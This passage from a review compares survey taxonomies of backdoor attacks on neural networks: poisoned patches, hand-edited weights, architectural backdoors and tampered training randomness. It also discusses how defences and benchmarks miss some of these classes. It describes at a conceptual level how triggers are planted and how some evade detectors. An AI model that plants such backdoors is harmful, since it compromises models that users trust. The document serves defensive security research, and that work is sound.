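BadNets is the special case in which T contains one pattern and λ₂ is 0, so the attacker ignores whether anyone can see the trigger. Here λ₁ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, which gives every example the same influence, as in ordinary training on the mixed data. With 50 poisoned and 950 clean examples, λ₁ is about 0.05. If λ₂ is infinite and D is 1 for any change larger than ε, the attacker has to keep every change within ε.

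Nearly all the types in the survey correspond to a part of this formula:

| What varies | Types of attack |
|---|---|
| D, whether someone can recognise the triggered input | Visible; invisible |
| The label on poisoned examples | Wrong ("poison-label"); correct ("clean-label") |
| T, the set of available patterns | One pattern ("non-optimized"); several ("optimized") |
| t, the pattern itself | Semantic or not; shared by all inputs or different for each |
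| η, the target mapping | One target label for all inputs; different labels |
| The training set | Known to the attacker ("white-box"); unknown ("black-box") |

The exception is the division into digital and physical attacks, which depends on whether the attacker adds the trigger on a computer or with a real object. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

Li and colleagues divide only the invisible attacks by label, so the correctly labelled cats with hats count as a clean-label attack only if "invisible" means that nobody would find the picture suspicious. The survey defines D in roughly that way, although the word "invisible" suggests a trigger that cannot be seen.

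The formula includes the weights but doesn't specify how the attacker sets them, so it could also cover an attacker who edits them directly. Li and colleagues use it only for poisoning, however, and put other attacks in a separate "non-poisoning-based" group, with one branch for changed weights and another for changed network structures. The formula can't cover changed structures because it holds the structure fixed. The trigger types apply only to poisoning attacks, even though a network with edited weights also needs a trigger.

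Li and colleagues' survey lists one attack as clean-label, though it fits that category badly. Clean-label attacks are supposed to use poisoned examples with correct labels, but this attack has no poisoned examples. It plants a backdoor by changing only the order in which the network sees its training examples.

### One formula for three kinds of attack

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, use one formula for backdoors, weight attacks and adversarial examples. It has three conditions:

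- **Stealthiness:** the attacker's change to the input or the weights is hard to notice.
- **Benign consistency:** the model agrees with people on ordinary inputs.
- **Adversarial inconsistency:** the model disagrees with people on the attacker's inputs and gives the attacker's label.

Each condition becomes a penalty, and the attacker minimises the sum. The three kinds of attack differ in what has to stay close to the original and in which model has to meet the other two conditions:

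| | What must stay close to the original | Which model must be right on clean inputs | Which model must give the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The input | The attacked model | The attacked model |
| Weight attack | The input and the weights | The clean and the attacked model | The attacked model |
| Adversarial example | The input | The clean model | The clean model |

The formulas for backdoors and adversarial examples are the same except for the model, which makes the relation between the two easy to see. Li and colleagues separate them less clearly. They argue, among other things, that a backdoor attacker knows the trigger without having to optimise it, but their taxonomy includes optimised triggers, some of which are universal adversarial perturbations.

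The line between backdoors and weight attacks is harder to defend. The weight-attack formula has every term of the backdoor formula plus two more, so a network with edited weights and a trigger satisfies both. The survey excludes such a network from the backdoor category by stating in its text that a backdoor attacker must manipulate the training data or the training procedure. Two networks that respond in the same way to the same yellow square can therefore fall into different categories. The weight-attack category also includes edits that make a model misclassify a few chosen ordinary inputs without a trigger.

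The formula measures the distance between the clean weights and the attacked ones, which makes sense only if both networks have the same structure. If the attacker adds a new component, that component's weights have no clean counterparts. The journal version (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of generative models and beneficial uses but keeps the same three kinds of attack.

### Sorting attacks by who controls what

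*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) begins with a threat model. Under *full control*, the attacker trains the model and can poison the data, choose the labels, and set the loss function and other training settings. The user can only check the finished model and the inputs it receives. Under *partial control*, the attacker influences only part of the training. If the attacker can't choose the labels of the poisoned examples, the attack is clean-label.

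The threat model also helps to sort defences. A method that searches the training set for poisoned examples is no help to a user who never receives it. Guo and colleagues therefore group defences by whether they examine the inputs, the model or the training data.

Guo and colleagues' formula for training is narrower than their threat model. It adds up the model's errors on clean and poisoned examples, where α is the poisoned share of the training set. If an attacker with full control tampers only with the random numbers used in training, α is 0 and the formula is the same as for honest training. They also mention attackers who change the weights after training, but explicitly exclude them.

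### NIST's terminology

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its glossary has no general entry for "backdoor", but it defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* as a poisoning attack that makes a model show attacker-selected behaviour on inputs that follow a backdoor pattern. A backdoor here is by definition a result of poisoning, but "poisoning" covers any interference with a model during training, including direct changes to the model.

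The taxonomy describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. This description fits a backdoor triggered by a sticker on a stop sign, but not one triggered by film reviews that mention Ed Wood, because the attacker doesn't have to write the reviews. It also doesn't fit architectural backdoors, which are malicious changes to a model's structure. Vassilev and colleagues list these under backdoor poisoning too, although they say that such attacks require access to the model's design or training environment.

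The glossary entry for *trojan* adds to the confusion because the word can mean two different things. The entry defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model, but also allows the word to be used interchangeably with "backdoor pattern", which the glossary defines as a change to a data sample.

Direct changes to a trained model have their own category, *model poisoning*. Its supply-chain branch includes an attack that manipulates the randomness of dropout to make a model worse at recognising chosen classes. This attack isn't a backdoor because it has no trigger. However, the text lists control over source code, such as the random number generator, as a capability that attackers can use to plant backdoors.

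NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues lists an error on the first page of the report's index of attacks, so the main text is a safer guide to where each attack belongs in the taxonomy.

### Five axes in a 2025 survey

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks along several independent axes, so one attack can appear under several headings. It represents a poisoned example as an altered image T(xᵢ; τᵢ) with a label yᵢ′. Here τᵢ denotes the settings of a trigger function, such as the position of a patch or the strength of a blend, rather than the function itself.

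These settings define the axis for trigger type, which can be a patch, blended pattern, semantic feature or transformation. The label yᵢ′ defines the labelling axis, since it can be correct or incorrect. The subscript on τᵢ allows a different trigger for each image, which is one option on an axis for how the model represents the backdoor. The model's output space defines the axis for the task, such as image classification or object detection.

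The remaining axis is the stage at which the attacker plants the backdoor: data poisoning, changes to the model's weights, or inference. The inference category overlaps with the others because almost every trigger has to appear at inference. The survey lists one attack, which generates a separate trigger for each image, under both data poisoning and inference. The inference category also includes universal perturbations that work without access to training. Wu and colleagues would call these adversarial examples, so the two surveys differ on whether they are backdoors.

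Abbasi and colleagues first list the defender's access as an axis of the threat model, that is, whether the defender can see the model's internals, only query it, or also inspect the training data. Their chapter on attacks then replaces this axis with the task, so the defender's access is part of the background and does not distinguish attacks.

### Axes that the cryptographic definitions suggest

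The cryptographic definitions distinguish backdoors mainly by what the detector can see, whether triggered inputs can be copied, and how strong the backdoor is. These criteria don't cover how the attacker planted the backdoor, because the definitions allow Backdoor to be any efficient algorithm.

"White-box" and "black-box" mean different things in different fields. For Li and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the training set. For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its data and architecture. In cryptography, a *white-box undetectable* backdoor is one that a detector can't find even with all the weights. Guo and colleagues also use the terms for defences, which is closer to the cryptographic usage. The signature backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues is a white-box attack in Vassilev and colleagues' terms, because the attacker may know everything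 about the model, but it is only black-box undetectable.

"Undetectable" also has more than one meaning. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Cao, Jia and colleagues planted a backdoor by changing one neuron in each layer before the output, along with some output weights. The attack needed no data, worked on 100% of triggered inputs and lowered accuracy by less than 3%. They prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, it is undetectable by several existing methods, including Neural Cleanse. This is much weaker than being undetectable by every efficient test. In a fully connected network, for example, their method leaves a first-layer neuron that ignores every pixel outside the trigger, and an auditor who knows the method can look for it.

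A proof that detection is hard in general may not be enough to show that a particular backdoor is undetectable. The survey by Li and colleagues describes TrojanNet, in which a secret rearrangement of the weights activates the backdoor. Its designers proved that deciding whether a model contains such a rearrangement is NP-complete, and the survey concludes that detection is almost impossible. But NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so the models that an attacker actually produces might still be easy to recognise. The cryptographic definition rules out this possibility.

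### Four attacks in each scheme

The differences are easiest to see with four attacks that plant a backdoor in different ways.

The first is the BadNets patch, which the attacker plants by poisoning the training data.

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) edited the weights of trained networks directly. They strengthened connections the network hardly used, so that a trigger would activate them and raise the score of the target label. Across four datasets and four architectures, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 3% at most. They define success with the same patch formula used for BadNets, and argue that planting a backdoor is separate from poisoning because poisoning is only one way to change the weights.

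An attacker creates an architectural backdoor by changing the network's structure. Cao and colleagues credit Bober-Irizar and colleagues with such an attack, and Li and colleagues describe others that insert a small malicious network into a larger one.

In the fourth attack, the attacker tampers only with the randomness of training, as in the random-feature construction.

| Scheme | Poisoned patch | Hand-edited weights | Changed architecture | Tampered randomness |
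|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Poisoning: visible | Non-poisoning: weights | Non-poisoning: structure | No clear place |
| Wu and colleagues | Backdoor: poisoned data | Weight attack | No variable in the formula | Backdoor: controlled training |
| Guo and colleagues | Corrupted labels | Left out explicitly | Not among the attacker's listed powers | Full control, but with α = 0 |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Backdoor poisoning | Model poisoning | Backdoor poisoning | Control over source code |
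| Abbasi and colleagues | Data poisoning: patch | Changed weights | No clear place | No clear place |
| Cryptographic axes | Detectable with queries; easy to copy | Detectable with queries; easy to copy | Depends on the added part | White-box undetectable; easy to copy; strength below one |

Only NIST's taxonomy and the cryptographic axes can place all four attacks, and they group them differently. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues group the patch attack with the changed architecture and list hand-edited weights separately. The cryptographic axes group the patch attack with hand-edited weights, because both backdoors respond to a simple pattern that a tester could try and an observer could copy.

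An architectural backdoor can fall almost anywhere on the cryptographic axes, depending on what the added component detects. A backdoor that recognises a yellow square is as easy to expose as BadNets, while the trigger for one that checks a digital signature is as hard to find and copy as in the signature backdoor.

The random-feature attack is the hardest to place in the surveys' taxonomies. Abbasi and colleagues have categories for poisoned data, for weights changed after training and for inputs at inference, but this attacker changes some of the weights before training starts and leaves the data unchanged. Li and colleagues' scheme has two possible categories for it, though neither is satisfactory. It could go with the attacks on weights or, by analogy with attacks that change the order of examples, with the clean-label attacks.

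### Effects on coverage, benchmarks and defences

Li and colleagues call their survey the first comprehensive one on backdoor attacks. It covers many kinds of trigger in detail, but its framework can be complete only for poisoning attacks. A reader assessing whether a model from an unknown supplier is safe needs a taxonomy that also covers other ways to plant a backdoor.

Benchmarks have the same problem. *BackdoorBench* (2024) includes 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 evaluations, or about 18 per attack-defence pair on average. More evaluations make the results for these 20 attacks more reliable, but they can't show how well a defence handles a kind of attack that isn't included. The benchmark's developers plan to expand it mainly to new applications and types of model, which is different from adding new ways of planting backdoors.

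The mix of attacks in a benchmark also affects a defence's average score. Suppose 19 attacks poison data and one edits weights. A defence that removes every poisoned example but does nothing about edited weights would stop 95% of the attacks. With ten of each, the same defence would stop 50%.

When a survey sorts attacks and defences into the same categories, an attack that has no category tends to have no matching defence either. Abbasi and colleagues sort both along the same axes so that readers can match a defence to an attack. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by five stages in a model's life, from before training to inference, and its companion survey uses the same stages for attacks.

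Putting an attack in the wrong category can mislead a defender. For backdoor poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues recommend cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger, and repairing the model by pruning or retraining it. A defender who follows this advice against an architectural backdoor will find nothing to clean in the data, and retraining will change the weights but not the architecture, where the backdoor is. Hong and colleagues found that many defences fail against hand-edited weights because their designers tacitly assumed that the attacker would use poisoning.

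Hong and colleagues doubt that any complete defence against hand-edited weights is possible. They suggest that a supplier should instead attach a cryptographic proof that it trained the model as agreed. A proof that covers the data, the architecture and every step of training rules out the first three attacks in the table, provided the agreed data and architecture are clean. To rule out the fourth, it must also cover the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out. A client whose list of attacks omits tampered randomness could easily accept a proof that doesn't cover the random numbers.
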